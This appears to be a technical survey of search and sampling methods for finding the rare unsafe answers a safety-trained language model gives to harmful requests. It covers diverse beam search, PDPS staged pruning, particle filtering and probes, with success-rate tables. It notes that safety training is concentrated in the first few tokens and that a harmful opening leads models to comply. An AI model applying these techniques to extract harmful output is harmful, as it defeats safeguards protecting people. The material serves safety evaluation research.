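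Two answers can also have different tokens but the same content. "Sorry, I cannot help with that" shifts the words of "I cannot help with that" to later positions, so the two have different tokens at every position and the penalty between them is zero. Vijayakumar and colleagues acknowledge that small shifts can avoid the penalty. They also tried penalising repeated phrases wherever they occur, and words with similar meanings, but the simple position-by-position penalty gave the best captions.

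Hajra and colleagues measured how varied the unsafe answers from Qwen2.5 7B were, with 64 answers per prompt. Diverse beam search produced less varied unsafe answers than plain sampling on all four test sets and all nine measures. On AdvBench, the average distance in meaning between two unsafe answers was 0.24 for diverse beam search and 0.31 for sampling. The averages cover only prompts where a method found at least two unsafe answers, so the two methods were not compared on exactly the same prompts.

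### Raising the penalty

A stronger penalty is the obvious thing to try when outputs are too similar. Hajra and colleagues tried it on Llama 2 7B with AdvBench requests, again with 64 answers per prompt. The last column gives the factor by which the penalty multiplies a token's probability after one earlier use.

| Diversity penalty | Attack success rate | Non-empty answers (of 64) | Factor per earlier use |
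|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 22.3 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 20% | 11.7 | 0.018 |
| 16 | 16% | 10.7 | 10⁻⁷ |
| 64 | 14% | 10.7 | 10⁻²⁸ |

Success fell as the penalty rose, and the number of non-empty answers halved. Hajra and colleagues blame the token-level penalty, which can disrupt coherent writing without leading the search to new content. At a penalty of 16 or more, a group will choose almost any unused token over repeating one, so the model's probabilities have little influence.

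The results also suggest that empty answers account for much of diverse beam search's poor performance. Even at a penalty of 1, about two thirds of the 64 answers were empty. The remaining 22 included an unsafe answer for 22% of the requests, compared with 18% for 64 sampled answers and 9% for 16. Per usable answer, diverse beam search did at least as well as sampling here. The lowest penalty tested was above the range that Vijayakumar and colleagues recommend. A stronger penalty clearly doesn't help on this model, but a weaker one might.

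### Diverse beam search against sampling

Hajra and colleagues ran both methods on four models, with a penalty of 1 and one partial answer per group. The table shows their attack success rates, averaged over AdvBench, JailbreakBench, MaliciousInstruct and HarmBench, with 100 requests from each.

| Model | Sampling, 16 answers | Diverse beam search, 16 | Sampling, 64 answers | Diverse beam search, 64 |
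|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.0% | 19.8% | 42.8% | 38.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 48.3% | 30.0% | 77.3% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.3% | 75.0% | 86.8% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 44.5% | 48.3% | 73.5% | 76.0% |

On Qwen2.5 7B, diverse beam search beat sampling on every test set, with both 16 and 64 answers. On Qwen3 14B, it did slightly better on average, but sampling did better on HarmBench with both 16 and 64 answers and on JailbreakBench with 64. The two methods were close on Llama 2 7B. On Llama 2 13B, sampling did better on every test set with both numbers of answers, and going from 16 to 64 answers helped diverse beam search far less.

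Diverse beam search seems to work when unsafe answers are fairly common and fail when they are rare, but this doesn't explain all the results. Qwen2.5 7B fits the pattern, and so does the more resistant Qwen3 32B in a further test on AdvBench, where diverse beam search reached 13% and sampling 15% with 64 answers each. But sampling produced unsafe answers slightly more often with Llama 2 13B than with Qwen3 14B, while diverse beam search did much worse on the Llama model. How a model divides its probability among openings probably matters as well as the total probability of unsafe answers. The number of empty answers may also matter, but Hajra and colleagues reported it only for Llama 2 7B.

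Ordinary beam search also has a mixed record. When Lin and colleagues used it as a baseline for BOA, it beat sampling on three of the eight models they tested, by at most three prompts out of 128.

Memory also limits beam search, which has to hold all its partial answers at once, but a tester can sample answers in as many batches as the hardware needs. With 64 answers from Llama 2 13B, diverse beam search ran out of memory on an A100 graphics processor when answers could be longer than 2,048 tokens.

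### Stochastic beam search

Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them*, turned beam search into a way of sampling without replacement, so no answer can come up twice. They start from a known trick that adds independent random noise to the log probability of every possible answer. The noise comes from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail. The answer with the highest noisy score is an ordinary random sample from the model, and the k highest-scoring answers are a sample of size k without replacement.

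There are too many possible answers to list, so Kool and colleagues draw the noise from the top of the tree downwards. The noisy score of a partial answer is the highest noisy score among all the complete answers that begin with it. When the search extends a partial answer, it draws noisy scores for the extensions so that the highest of them equals the partial answer's score. Keeping the k highest-scoring partial answers at each step is then guaranteed to find the k complete answers with the highest noisy scores. The number of model runs grows only in proportion to k and to the length of the answers.

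Because stochastic beam search passes the noise down in this way, an unlikely partial answer that gets one lucky draw keeps that advantage at later steps. If the program drew fresh noise at every step, the partial answer would have to be lucky again each time, and it would finish far less often than its probability warrants.

Sampling without replacement helps more when ordinary samples often repeat. If A, B, C and D were complete answers, three draws would include D 15.5% of the time without replacement, compared with 5.7% for ordinary sampling. Kool and colleagues tested the method on translation, where a few good outputs have much of the probability. Its estimates of translation quality varied less than those from ordinary sampling at temperatures below 0.5, but were about equally good at 0.5. Long answers at temperature 1 seldom repeat word for word, so the benefit for harmful requests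 is probably small. The method excludes only exact duplicates, so it can still return the same refusal in 64 different wordings.

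## Staged search: growing a pool in blocks and cutting it down

Beam search compares partial answers after every token and only by how likely they are, while staged search compares them by content after each block of tokens. In Welleck and colleagues' terms, beam search is a token-level algorithm and staged search is a meta-generation algorithm, which is a program that calls the model repeatedly and works with the text it returns.

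### The PDPS algorithm

The tester gives PDPS a prompt and two lists of numbers. The first list sets the pool size at each stage, and each number is smaller than the one before. The second sets the length of each block, and its numbers add up to the maximum answer length.

1. **Start.** Open as many empty answers to the prompt as the first pool size allows.
2. **Expand.** Have the model add a block of randomly sampled tokens to every partial answer in the pool.
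3. **Select.** Keep as many partial answers as the next pool size allows and discard the rest.
4. **Repeat** steps 2 and 3 until the pool has its final size.
5. **Finish.** Have the model add the last block to each survivor.

The harm judge reads only the finished answers. Nothing in the first four steps looks for harm.

Hajra and colleagues sampled the blocks with temperature and top-p at 1 and no top-k limit, so the decoder never ruled out a token. To make the answers more varied, they also added a fixed random suffix to each request, both for PDPS and the methods they compared it with. The comparison is fair in that respect, but the success rates were measured on slightly altered requests and could differ without the suffix.

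To produce 16 answers, they used pools of 1,024, 256, 64 and 16 and blocks of 64, 64, 128 and 256 tokens.

| Stage | Partial answers | Tokens added to each | Length afterwards | Number kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 64 | 64 | 256 |
| 2 | 256 | 64 | 128 | 64 |
| 3 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 256 | 512 | all |

To produce 64 answers, they used pools of 1,024, 256 and 64 and blocks of 64, 64 and 384.

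| Stage | Partial answers | Tokens added to each | Length afterwards | Number kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 64 | 64 | 256 |
| 2 | 256 | 64 | 128 | 64 |
| 3 | 64 | 384 | 512 | all |

Both schedules have the same first two stages. The longer one then cuts the pool again at 256 tokens, while the shorter one completes all 64 remaining partial answers.

Many refusals fit within a single 64-token block. Refusals from Llama 3.1 8B average about 23 tokens, and if other models' refusals are as short, most will end before the first cut.

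### Which partial answers to keep

The selection step gives a score to each possible set of survivors:

score = mean quality + λ × mean distance between pairs

The quality of a partial answer is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. For s tokens, that is

q = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₛ)^(1/s)

Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6 give a quality of 0.65. Unlike the score in beam search, the geometric mean stays about the same as an answer gets longer, provided the new tokens are about as likely as the old ones.

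This measure rewards fluent text and, by design, ignores safety. Hajra and colleagues considered using a harm judge's score instead. They expect that this might find more unsafe answers, but that it would also make the search miss kinds of failure the judge doesn't recognise.

The distance between two partial answers comes from the model's own internal numbers. For each token it processes, the model computes a long list of numbers in its last layer and derives the next-token scores from that list. Hajra and colleagues average these lists over a partial answer, which gives one vector per partial answer, and take the angle between two vectors u and v as the distance:

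d(u, v) = arccos( u · v / (|u| |v|) )

Two refusals worded differently should have similar vectors, so this distance can detect the reworded refusals that the penalty in diverse beam search misses.

Hajra and colleagues set λ to 64. With angles in radians, one degree is 0.0175, so an extra degree of mean distance adds 64 × 0.0175 = 1.12 to the score. This outweighs the largest possible difference in mean quality, which is 1, so quality affects the choice only when mean distances are within a degree of each other.

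### Choosing two from four

Suppose four partial answers remain and the program has to keep two. R1, R2 and R3 are almost the same refusal, and U begins to comply.

| Partial answer | Quality | Angle to R1 | Angle to R2 | Angle to R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.90 | – | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| R2 | 0.88 | 0.05 | – | 0.04 |
| R3 | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |
| U | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

Ranking by quality alone would keep R1 and R2. With λ at 64, the six possible pairs score as follows.

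| Pair | Mean quality | 64 × angle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2 and U | 0.64 | 52.48 | 53.12 |
| R1 and U | 0.65 | 51.20 | 51.85 |
| R3 and U | 0.63 | 49.92 | 50.55 |
| R1 and R3 | 0.88 | 3.84 | 4.72 |
| R1 and R2 | 0.89 | 3.20 | 4.09 |
| R2 and R3 | 0.87 | 2.56 | 3.43 |

Every pair that contains U scores far higher than every pair of refusals, even though U is much less fluent. The search keeps U because it differs from the refusals, and it would keep a harmless but unusual answer for the same reason.

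### Why the program settles for a good set

With four partial answers, a program can score every possible pair. The first real selection picks 256 partial answers out of 1,024, which can be done in more than 10²⁴⁸ ways, too many to score each one.

No known method finds the best set efficiently in every case. Borodin, Jain and colleagues (2012), in *Max-Sum Diversification, Monotone Submodular Functions and Dynamic Updates*, note that the problem is NP-hard even when quality plays no part, because the clique problem can be converted into it. A clique is a group of points in a network that are all linked to each other, and deciding whether a network contains a clique of a given size is NP-hard. The conversion gives linked points a distance of 2 and unlinked points a distance of 1. A set then has a mean distance of 2 exactly when it is a clique, so a fast method for finding the most spread-out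 set would also find cliques fast.

PDPS uses a greedy method instead. It builds the set one partial answer at a time, and for a set of size n it always adds the s with the highest value of

q(s) / n + λ / (n(n − 1)) × (sum of distances from s to those already chosen)

The program first takes the most fluent partial answer, R1 in the example, because it has nothing yet to measure distance from. It then calculates a value for each remaining candidate, equal to half its quality plus 32 times its angle to R1. This gives 2.04 for R2, 2.35 for R3 and 25.80 for U, so the program keeps R1 and U. Their score of 51.85 is 98% of the best possible. Any λ above 0.64 would have led to the same choice.

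The method is also fast because the program keeps a running total of each candidate's distance to the chosen set and updates it after each addition. Choosing 256 candidates from 1,024 takes roughly 230,000 distance calculations, which is very little computation compared with running the model.

Hajra and colleagues state that the greedy method always reaches at least half the best possible score. The reason is easiest to see with two survivors. Suppose the best pair, x and y, are a distance D apart, and the program has already chosen another partial answer, a. By the triangle inequality, the distances from a to x and from a to y add up to at least D, so the program can always choose a second answer at least D/2 away from a. Borodin and colleagues prove the general case by adding up similar inequalities over all the steps.

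Borodin and colleagues' proof is for a slightly different rule, which halves the weight on quality, whereas the rule that Hajra and colleagues print halves the weight on distance. The printed rule with λ at 64 is the same as Borodin and colleagues' rule with λ at 16, so the proof guarantees half the optimum for λ at 16. Distance dominates the score at both values, so the difference hardly matters in practice.

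A better guarantee is probably impossible. *Result Diversification by Multi-objective Evolutionary Algorithms with Theoretical Guarantees* (2021) describes one half as the best ratio that any polynomial-time method can achieve. Borodin and colleagues explain that the evidence for this limit rests on the assumption that it is hard to find a large clique hidden in a random network.

However, a guarantee of half the best score is weak here. If all the partial answers were between 30 and 60 degrees apart, practically any selection would meet it, including a random one. The guarantee also covers only the score, and a set with no unsafe partial answers could still score very well.

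### What the distance rule favours

The survivors can have a high mean distance even when some of them are nearly identical. Suppose a pool has several refusals at 0 degrees on an arc, several unsafe openings at 30 degrees and several pieces of nonsense at 60 degrees, and the program has to keep four. Two refusals and two pieces of nonsense have a mean distance of 40 degrees. Swapping one of them for an unsafe opening lowers the mean to 35 degrees, so the best set under the rule contains near-duplicates from both ends and no unsafe openings.

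Nobody has reported whether real partial answers are positioned this way. If nonsense tends to lie furthest from refusals, PDPS will fill many of its places with nonsense. In the earlier example, a fifth partial answer with a quality of only 0.05 and an angle of 0.90 to R1 would have taken U's place. At least one of the PDPS answers that Hajra and colleagues print as samples of unsafe output is barely coherent.

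Another option is to maximise the smallest distance between any two survivors, so that a single pair of near-duplicates gives the whole set a low score. According to *Result Diversification by Multi-objective Evolutionary Algorithms with Theoretical Guarantees*, the known greedy method for this rule guarantees only a quarter of the best score. The guarantee of one half is also weak, so the lower figure is little reason to reject this rule, which would be worth testing.

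### How sensitive the search is to its settings

Hajra and colleagues varied λ, temperature and top-p one at a time, using Qwen2.5 7B and requests from AdvBench.

Success rose with λ at first and then levelled off, as expected from the arithmetic above. Once distance determines nearly every choice, a larger λ can't change many of them. A tester therefore doesn't need to tune λ precisely.

With top-p, success kept rising all the way to 1, where the decoder cuts off nothing.

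Temperature was the only setting that lowered success when raised too far. Success rose between temperatures of 0.4 and 1 and then fell, which Hajra and colleagues attribute to increasingly random answers. Plain sampling on the same model showed no such fall. PDPS probably suffers more because its selection rule selects for unusual text, so it may discard a coherent partial answer to keep a nonsensical one. Plain sampling completes nonsense only as often as the model produces it.

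Hajra and colleagues chose λ from these tests, which cover one model and one set of requests. That model and request set also form one of the sixteen pairings in their main comparison, but the choice can't have helped PDPS much there, since the success rate barely changed near the chosen value. The best temperature could easily be different for a model that becomes incoherent at a lower temperature. Hajra and colleagues report no comparable tests of the block lengths or pool sizes.

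### Pruning can only lose unsafe answers

PDPS continues each survivor exactly once. Suppose each of the 1,024 starting answers has its own fixed sequence of random draws. If the model finished all of them, it would produce 1,024 complete answers, as in best-of-n sampling. PDPS stops most of them early and finishes the others with the same draws, so its 16 or 64 answers are a subset of those 1,024. If all 1,024 are safe, PDPS finds no unsafe answer.

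Best-of-n sampling with n equal to the starting pool therefore sets a ceiling for PDPS. How close PDPS gets to the ceiling depends on the retention rate, r, which is the share of partial answers that would have ended unsafe and that survive every cut. If each of them survives independently with probability r, then

P(at least one unsafe answer) = 1 − (1 − ρ × r)^1024

For a prompt with ρ = 0.002, this gives:

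| Retention rate | At least one unsafe answer |
|---|---|
| 100% (nothing discarded) | 87.1% |
| 80% | 80.6% |
| 50% | 64.1% |
| 6.25% (64 survivors chosen at random) | 12.0% |

Random pruning does exactly as well as drawing 64 answers from the start, so the selection has to beat chance just to make up for the tokens used on discarded partial answers. Pruning saves the tokens that finishing those answers would have used.

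Hajra and colleagues call the score from 1,024 full samples an empirical upper bound, but PDPS with 64 answers scored slightly higher on three of their sixteen pairs of model and test set. Pruning can't have caused this, so either the two methods had different random draws or their set-ups differed in some way not described in the paper.

The same ceiling applies to any search that shrinks its pool and continues each survivor once. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024) describes such a search for a single good answer. It starts as many answers as the graphics processor's memory can hold and extends them until the memory is full. A reward model, which predicts how much people would like a text, then scores the partial answers. The program discards those below a cutoff, continues the others in the freed memory, and finally returns the highest-scoring answer. Losing a few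 good candidates matters less when looking for one good answer than when looking for rare failures, where the starting pool may contain only one or two unsafe answers.

### Copying the survivors

A search can get past the ceiling by copying promising partial answers and continuing each copy separately. Suppose that 1% of first blocks are promising, that a promising block leads to an unsafe answer 20% of the time, and that no other block does. This gives ρ = 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, the same as before.

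Among 1,024 first blocks, about ten are promising. If the search keeps all ten and continues each once, it finds two unsafe answers on average, but 12.9% of the time it finds none. If it instead fills 64 places with copies of the promising blocks, each continuation has a 20% chance of producing an unsafe answer, so the search finds about 13 on average. The next table compares the two approaches for different starting pools.

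| First blocks sampled | At least one is promising | Success if each continues once | Success with 64 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 47.4% | 12.0% | 47.4% |
| 256 | 92.4% | 40.1% | 92.4% |
| 1,024 | nearly 100% | 87.1% | nearly 100% |

With copying, finding a promising block is practically enough. With 256 first blocks, copying succeeds more often than continuing each of 1,024 once.

The table assumes that the search correctly identifies promising blocks. If it doesn't, copying wastes more of the pool. PDPS wastes one place when it keeps a worthless partial answer, but a search that copies that answer 64 times wastes all of them. The unsafe answers found by copying also share an opening, so they are less varied, which matters if they will be used for training. Adding copying to PDPS would require changing its present rule, because a copy is at distance zero from its original.

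Particle filtering is the best-known method of this kind. Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025), in *Rollout Roulette*, use it to solve mathematics problems with a pool of fixed size. After each step of the solution, a reward model scores every partial answer. The program then draws a new pool of the same size from the old one, with replacement, and gives each partial answer a probability that grows with its score:

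P(choose i) = exp(wᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ)

If four partial answers score 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, their chances of being picked on each draw are 36%, 24%, 24% and 16%. After four draws, the best partial answer has 1.4 copies on average but a 17% chance of disappearing, and the worst has about an even chance of surviving. Puri and colleagues chose random draws because the reward model is often wrong, and a search that relies on it completely will end up with answers that merely score well. They report that, as computing increased, success on mathematics problems grew 4 to 16 times faster than it did for searches that always keep the highest scorers.

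But random draws don't fully solve the problem of bad scores. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found that reward models consistently overrate partial solutions relative to how often they turn out to be correct. The pool can then fill up with copies of a partial solution that scored well early, before the search has tried many others. The paper proposes a version of particle filtering that keeps the pool varied, which makes it more like PDPS.

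*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies copying to harmful text. At each checkpoint, the program sorts the partial answers into groups and gives every group about the same number of places. It copies members of small groups to fill their places and drops members of large ones. It groups partial answers by the model's internal numbers early in the answer and by a harm score later. Each partial answer has a weight, which the program needs only for estimating ρ.

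The grouping is essential. In one test, a very small model continuing a children's story produced toxic text about once in 80,000 tries. When the groups were based on the model's internal numbers and later on a toxicity score, 77% of the final stories were toxic in the most efficient version, and about 3% of runs found no toxic story. With random groups, 0.1% were toxic and 91% of runs found none. Plain sampling with the same number of stories would find none about 84% of the time, so copying without a useful signal was no improvement.

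The results for harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B were much weaker. The next table gives the share of harmful answers. The figures for plain sampling come from 10,000 answers.

| Type of request | Plain sampling | Weighted ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 2.3% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.61% |

Copying clearly helped only with the rarest of the three failures, and for hate and harassment it found fewer failures than plain sampling would have. One likely reason is that every group, including groups of harmless answers, gets an equal share of the places. Equal shares make sense for estimating ρ, which was Liu and colleagues' goal, but a search for failures would give more places to the groups most likely to contain them.

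Copies of a partial answer diverge as soon as the model samples the next block. In other settings, the program has to make the copies differ. For example, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses adaptive multilevel splitting on points in a space of numbers. The program discards the lowest-scoring points, copies the others, and shifts each copy by small random steps that keep its score above the current threshold.

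### Successive halving

The PDPS schedule resembles successive halving, a method for bandit problems. In a bandit problem, someone has to divide a limited number of trials among many options, called arms. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, used the method to choose settings for training machine learning models. Each arm is one combination of settings, and each trial is a little more training. The program trains all the models briefly, discards the worse half, trains the rest for longer, and repeats until one model remains.

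Each round gets the same share of the total budget, so each halving doubles the amount per remaining arm. By contrast, PDPS's 16-answer schedule puts 70% of the tokens into the first stage, 17% into the second, 9% into the third and 4% into the last. An equal split over the same pools would need blocks of about 6, 24, 96 and 386 tokens. The program would then discard three quarters of the partial answers after about six tokens, when many would have almost no content.

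Jamieson and Talwalkar prove when it is safe to discard an arm early. Each arm is a model whose error settles towards a final value as it trains. The better of two models is certain to be ahead once each model's error is within half the gap between their final values of its own final value. A clearly bad model can therefore be ruled out after a few trials, and only close rivals need many. Suppose there are 1,024 arms, telling the best from the second best takes 1,000 trials each, and 10 trials are enough to rule out any of the others. Giving every arm 1,000 trials takes about a million in total. Jamieson and Talwalkar's bound for successive halving is about 225,000.

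This guarantee doesn't apply to staged search. PDPS never estimates how harmful a partial answer will turn out to be, so it has no harm ranking that could become more accurate as answers get longer. Replacing its quality measure with a harm score would provide one, but the search could still discard an answer that opens like a refusal and complies later, much as successive halving can discard a model that learns slowly at first.

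A model in training also has a final error that further trials reveal, whereas the ending of a partial answer doesn't exist until the language model samples it. In the copying example, a promising block ends unsafe 20% of the time, so even a perfect score after the first block could only give that 20% probability.

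## How much a partial answer reveals about its ending

That 20% is an example of the ideal score for pruning, which is the probability that an answer ends unsafe given its prefix:

g(prefix) = P(finished answer is unsafe | prefix)

For a finished answer, g is 1 if the answer is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. For a shorter one, it is the average of g over the possible next tokens u, weighted by their probabilities:

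g(prefix) = Σᵤ p(u | prefix) × g(prefix + u)

In the toy vocabulary at temperature 1, suppose g is 0 after A or B, 1% after C and 50% after D. Before the first token, g is then 0.142 × 0.01 + 0.019 × 0.5, or about 1.1%.

That starting value is ρ, so computing g for every prefix would already give the unsafe probability. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* uses this to explain why the ideal score is impractical to compute. An exact calculation would have to follow every continuation to its end, and there are far too many. Training a second model to predict g is also difficult, because ordinary sampling yields only one unsafe example per 1/ρ answers. Practical scorers therefore learn from unsafe answers to other prompts or from other models, so their accuracy on the prompt being tested is uncertain.

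If g were available, safe answers would rarely look dangerous. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, use the same quantity to prevent harm by blocking any token after which a safe ending becomes too unlikely. The recursion makes g a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its current one. They use this property to limit how often an answer that ends safe can look dangerous along the way. For a prompt with ρ = 0.002, at most 0.2% of safe answers ever pass through a prefix with g above 50%. Among 1,024 sampled answers, about two would end unsafe, and on average at most about two of the safe ones would ever pass through such a prefix. The limit no longer holds for a learned estimate of g, so Einbinder and colleagues reset their threshold using a separate set of safe answers.

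Timing is the harder problem for a search. For an answer that ends unsafe, g rises from 0.2% at the start to 100% at the end, and pruning after 64 tokens can use only the part of that rise that has happened by then.

### Safety training and the first few tokens

In many models, most of what a partial answer reveals about its ending probably appears very early. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with the same models before safety training. They fed both versions harmful answers to 330 requests and measured the KL divergence between their next-token distributions at each position, which is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model predicts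 much the same next tokens as the version without safety training.

In a second experiment, Qi and colleagues started the safety-trained models partway into a harmful answer and let them continue. As the given opening got longer, the share of harmful results quickly rose from near zero to over 50%. In the terms used here, g rose this much within a short opening, which helps a method that prunes early.

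They attribute the pattern to safety training. People who write example answers don't begin them harmfully and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no penalty for what would follow one.

Safety training can also affect later parts of an answer. When Qi and colleagues added training examples that start harmfully and turn into refusals, the two versions diverged more at later positions. *SAVeR²* (2026) presents a method for training reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. On safety questions, the trained model's divergence from the original stays high well past the opening. Such a model is probably more likely to return to a safe answer after an unsafe opening, so an early prefix would be less useful for predicting the ending.

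*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as concentrated in the first few tokens, but its own model first writes an assessment of the request and then a token that records its decision. The divergence is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. Pruning in the middle of the assessment would therefore be too early, and the first block for this model should extend past the decision token. These conclusions about pruning are inferences, because both papers measure models trained by their own methods and neither searches for unsafe answers.

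### Answers that refuse first and comply later

An answer can also open with a refusal and then do what the request asks. Qi and colleagues give some evidence of how often this happens. They made models begin their answers with a short refusal phrase. For Llama 2 7B without safety training, this lowered the share of the 330 requests answered harmfully from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For Gemma 7B without safety training, the share fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. The safety-trained versions gave no harmful answers after a refusal phrase.

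Zero out of 330 rules out a rate much above 1%, but not a rate of one in a thousand. At that rate, refusals that later turn into compliance would add about 0.001 to ρ, which is half the total for a prompt with ρ = 0.002. An early cut would lose nearly all of these answers because they would still look like ordinary refusals at that point.

A search can tell whether an answer has ended without extra computation. An answer that has reached its end token has a g of exactly 0 or 1, so the search can judge it once and replace it with another. Most refusals have probably ended by 64 tokens, so one that is still going has more chance of turning into something else, though it may just be wordy.

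Ordinary collections of unsafe answers are a poor test of this case because most of the answers become harmful near the start, as *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group's AI Security Lab, observes. The lab therefore built a benchmark in which some answers put background information or a disclaimer before the harmful part, and others deal with several harmless questions first. The benchmark measures how quickly a monitor reacts once the harm begins, but it could also measure how many such answers early pruning would discard. The lab assembled these answers artificially, so the benchmark can't show how often models produce them.

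### Substitutes for the ideal score

| Substitute | Extra computing | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from the other candidates | Very little, given access to the model's internal numbers | Unsafe openings that resemble refusals |
| Harm judge on unfinished text | A run of a second model for each partial answer | Answers that are still harmless at the cut |
| Probe on internal states | Under 0.5% more time per token, plus the cost of training | Failures unlike its training examples |
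| Trial continuations | Several finished answers for each partial answer | Unsafe endings too rare to appear in a few trials |

The first of these is the rule in PDPS, which assumes that unsafe answers lie away from refusals. To check this, Hajra and colleagues had Llama 2 13B answer each of three harmful prompts 1,024 times. They plotted the vector that PDPS uses for each answer in two dimensions with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points together. For most prompts, the unsafe answers formed compact clusters largely apart from the safe ones. When they repeated this with three prompts on Qwen2.5 7B, two of the plots showed clear clusters. In the third, safe and unsafe answers overlapped considerably, although the unsafe ones were more common on one side.

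Hajra and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and suggest that a better way of representing the answers would separate them more clearly. They also say that they observed the separation but can't guarantee it, and that PDPS may do poorly on a model or prompt where the separation doesn't hold.

These plots are weak support for pruning a pool after 64 tokens. They show sampled answers rather than first blocks, and answers that end far apart may begin alike. UMAP also distorts large distances, which matter most to the selection rule. The search results are better evidence, because PDPS finds unsafe answers for many more prompts than plain sampling does with the same number of finished answers. Random pruning could not do this, so the first blocks must contain some useful information, at least for the models tested.

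### Judges that read unfinished text

Most harm judges learn from complete answers. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues tested such a judge on answers as they were generated. The judge was a classifier based on ModernBERT, a small language model for analysing text. It wrongly flagged 3.1% of harmless answers when it checked them whole and 9.3% when it checked them along the way. It caught about 96% of harmful answers in both cases. Some of the extra false alarms probably come from checking each answer many times, which gives the judge more chances to make a mistake.

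Li and colleagues then trained a monitor for unfinished text, using labels for individual tokens as well as whole answers. It scored above 0.95 on macro F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, after seeing on average the first 18% of an answer. But the harm in these answers often starts early. In harmful answers to harmful requests, 46% of all sentences were harmful. The 18% figure therefore measures how soon harm becomes visible, and is little evidence of whether a judge can predict harm that has not started. The token labels are also rough, because Li and colleagues marked every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence as harmful. *SingProbe Technical Report* reports that manual inspection found substantial errors in the labels.

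Li and colleagues built their monitor to stop harmful answers before users see them. On a live service, a false alarm cuts off a harmless answer, but in a search it only takes up a place in the pool. At a false alarm rate of 9.3%, a monitor would flag about 95 harmless answers in a pool of 1,024 partial answers, and all of them would fit among the 256 that PDPS keeps at its first cut. A miss, however, can lose the only unsafe answer in the pool. A judge used for pruning can therefore flag answers much more readily than one that gives the final verdict.

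### Probes on the model's internal states

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a language model computes while it writes. SingProbe uses those from three layers to score the risk at every token. It added less than 0.5% to the time per token, because the language model has already done most of the computation. Ant Group's lab trained it mostly on labels for whole answers and gave more weight to the tokens that look riskiest, so that the harmless beginning of an unsafe answer counts for less. The lab has released versions for 29 open models.

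A common measure for such scores is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe item scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. An uninformative score has an AUC of 0.5. To see how the AUC affects a search, suppose the scores of safe and unsafe partial answers follow two bell curves of equal width, and the search cuts 1,024 partial answers to 64 in one step.

| AUC | Retention rate | At least one unsafe answer when ρ = 0.002 |
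|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6% | 12% |
| 0.70 | 21% | 35% |
| 0.80 | 37% | 53% |
| 0.90 | 61% | 71% |
| 0.95 | 79% | 80% |

Pruning by even a mediocre score is far better than pruning at random. On three tests of streamed text, SingProbe's average AUC for individual tokens was 0.948, compared with 0.899 for the best of the separate monitoring models. These figures measure how well harm is recognised once it is in the text, and the AUC for predicting it from a harmless opening is probably lower.

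The lab tested directly whether SingProbe's score predicts how an answer will end. It collected 500 pairs of a request and the beginning of an answer that was still safe, 350 of them from answers that later became unsafe. For each pair, it recorded the score at the last token, let the model write eight continuations, and had a separate judge label them. About 2% of the continuations ended unsafe in the lowest band of scores and 43% in the highest, compared with 12% overall. SingProbe clearly detects something predictive before the harm appears, but some of it may concern the request. If dangerous requests get both higher scores and worse endings, the probe could do well on this test without being able to rank different beginnings of an answer to the same request, which a search requires.

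A second experiment was closer to pruning. The lab chose 16 beginnings for which three to five of the eight continuations had ended unsafe, and sampled 24 blocks of 64 tokens from each. It then sampled eight new continuations for each of the resulting 384 partial answers. To make answers safer, the lab removed the partial answers with the highest scores and measured how many continuations of the rest were unsafe. An oracle removed the partial answers whose continuations had ended unsafe most often.

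| Partial answers removed | Random | SingProbe | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% unsafe | 53% | 53% |
| 90% | 76% unsafe | 22% | near 0% |

A search for failures would instead keep the high scorers. The same figures imply that keeping the top half would retain about 65% of the unsafe endings, close to the maximum possible when 76% of all endings are unsafe. Discarding only the lowest tenth would lose about 3% of the unsafe endings, while discarding a random tenth would lose about 10%.

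However, this test was easy for a search. Because 76% of the endings were unsafe, a partial answer chosen at random was usually a good choice, whereas staged search has to find perhaps two good ones in 1,024. The 76% is also higher than expected. By the recursion for g, the average over the sampled blocks should match the rate for the beginnings they came from, which was between 38% and 63% in the first eight continuations. The lab asked for distinct blocks, which may explain the difference, since removing repeated refusals would raise the unsafe share.

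### Trial continuations

The most direct way to estimate g is to continue a partial answer several times and count the unsafe endings. This requires no training and no assumptions about how unsafe answers begin, but a judge still has to read the endings.

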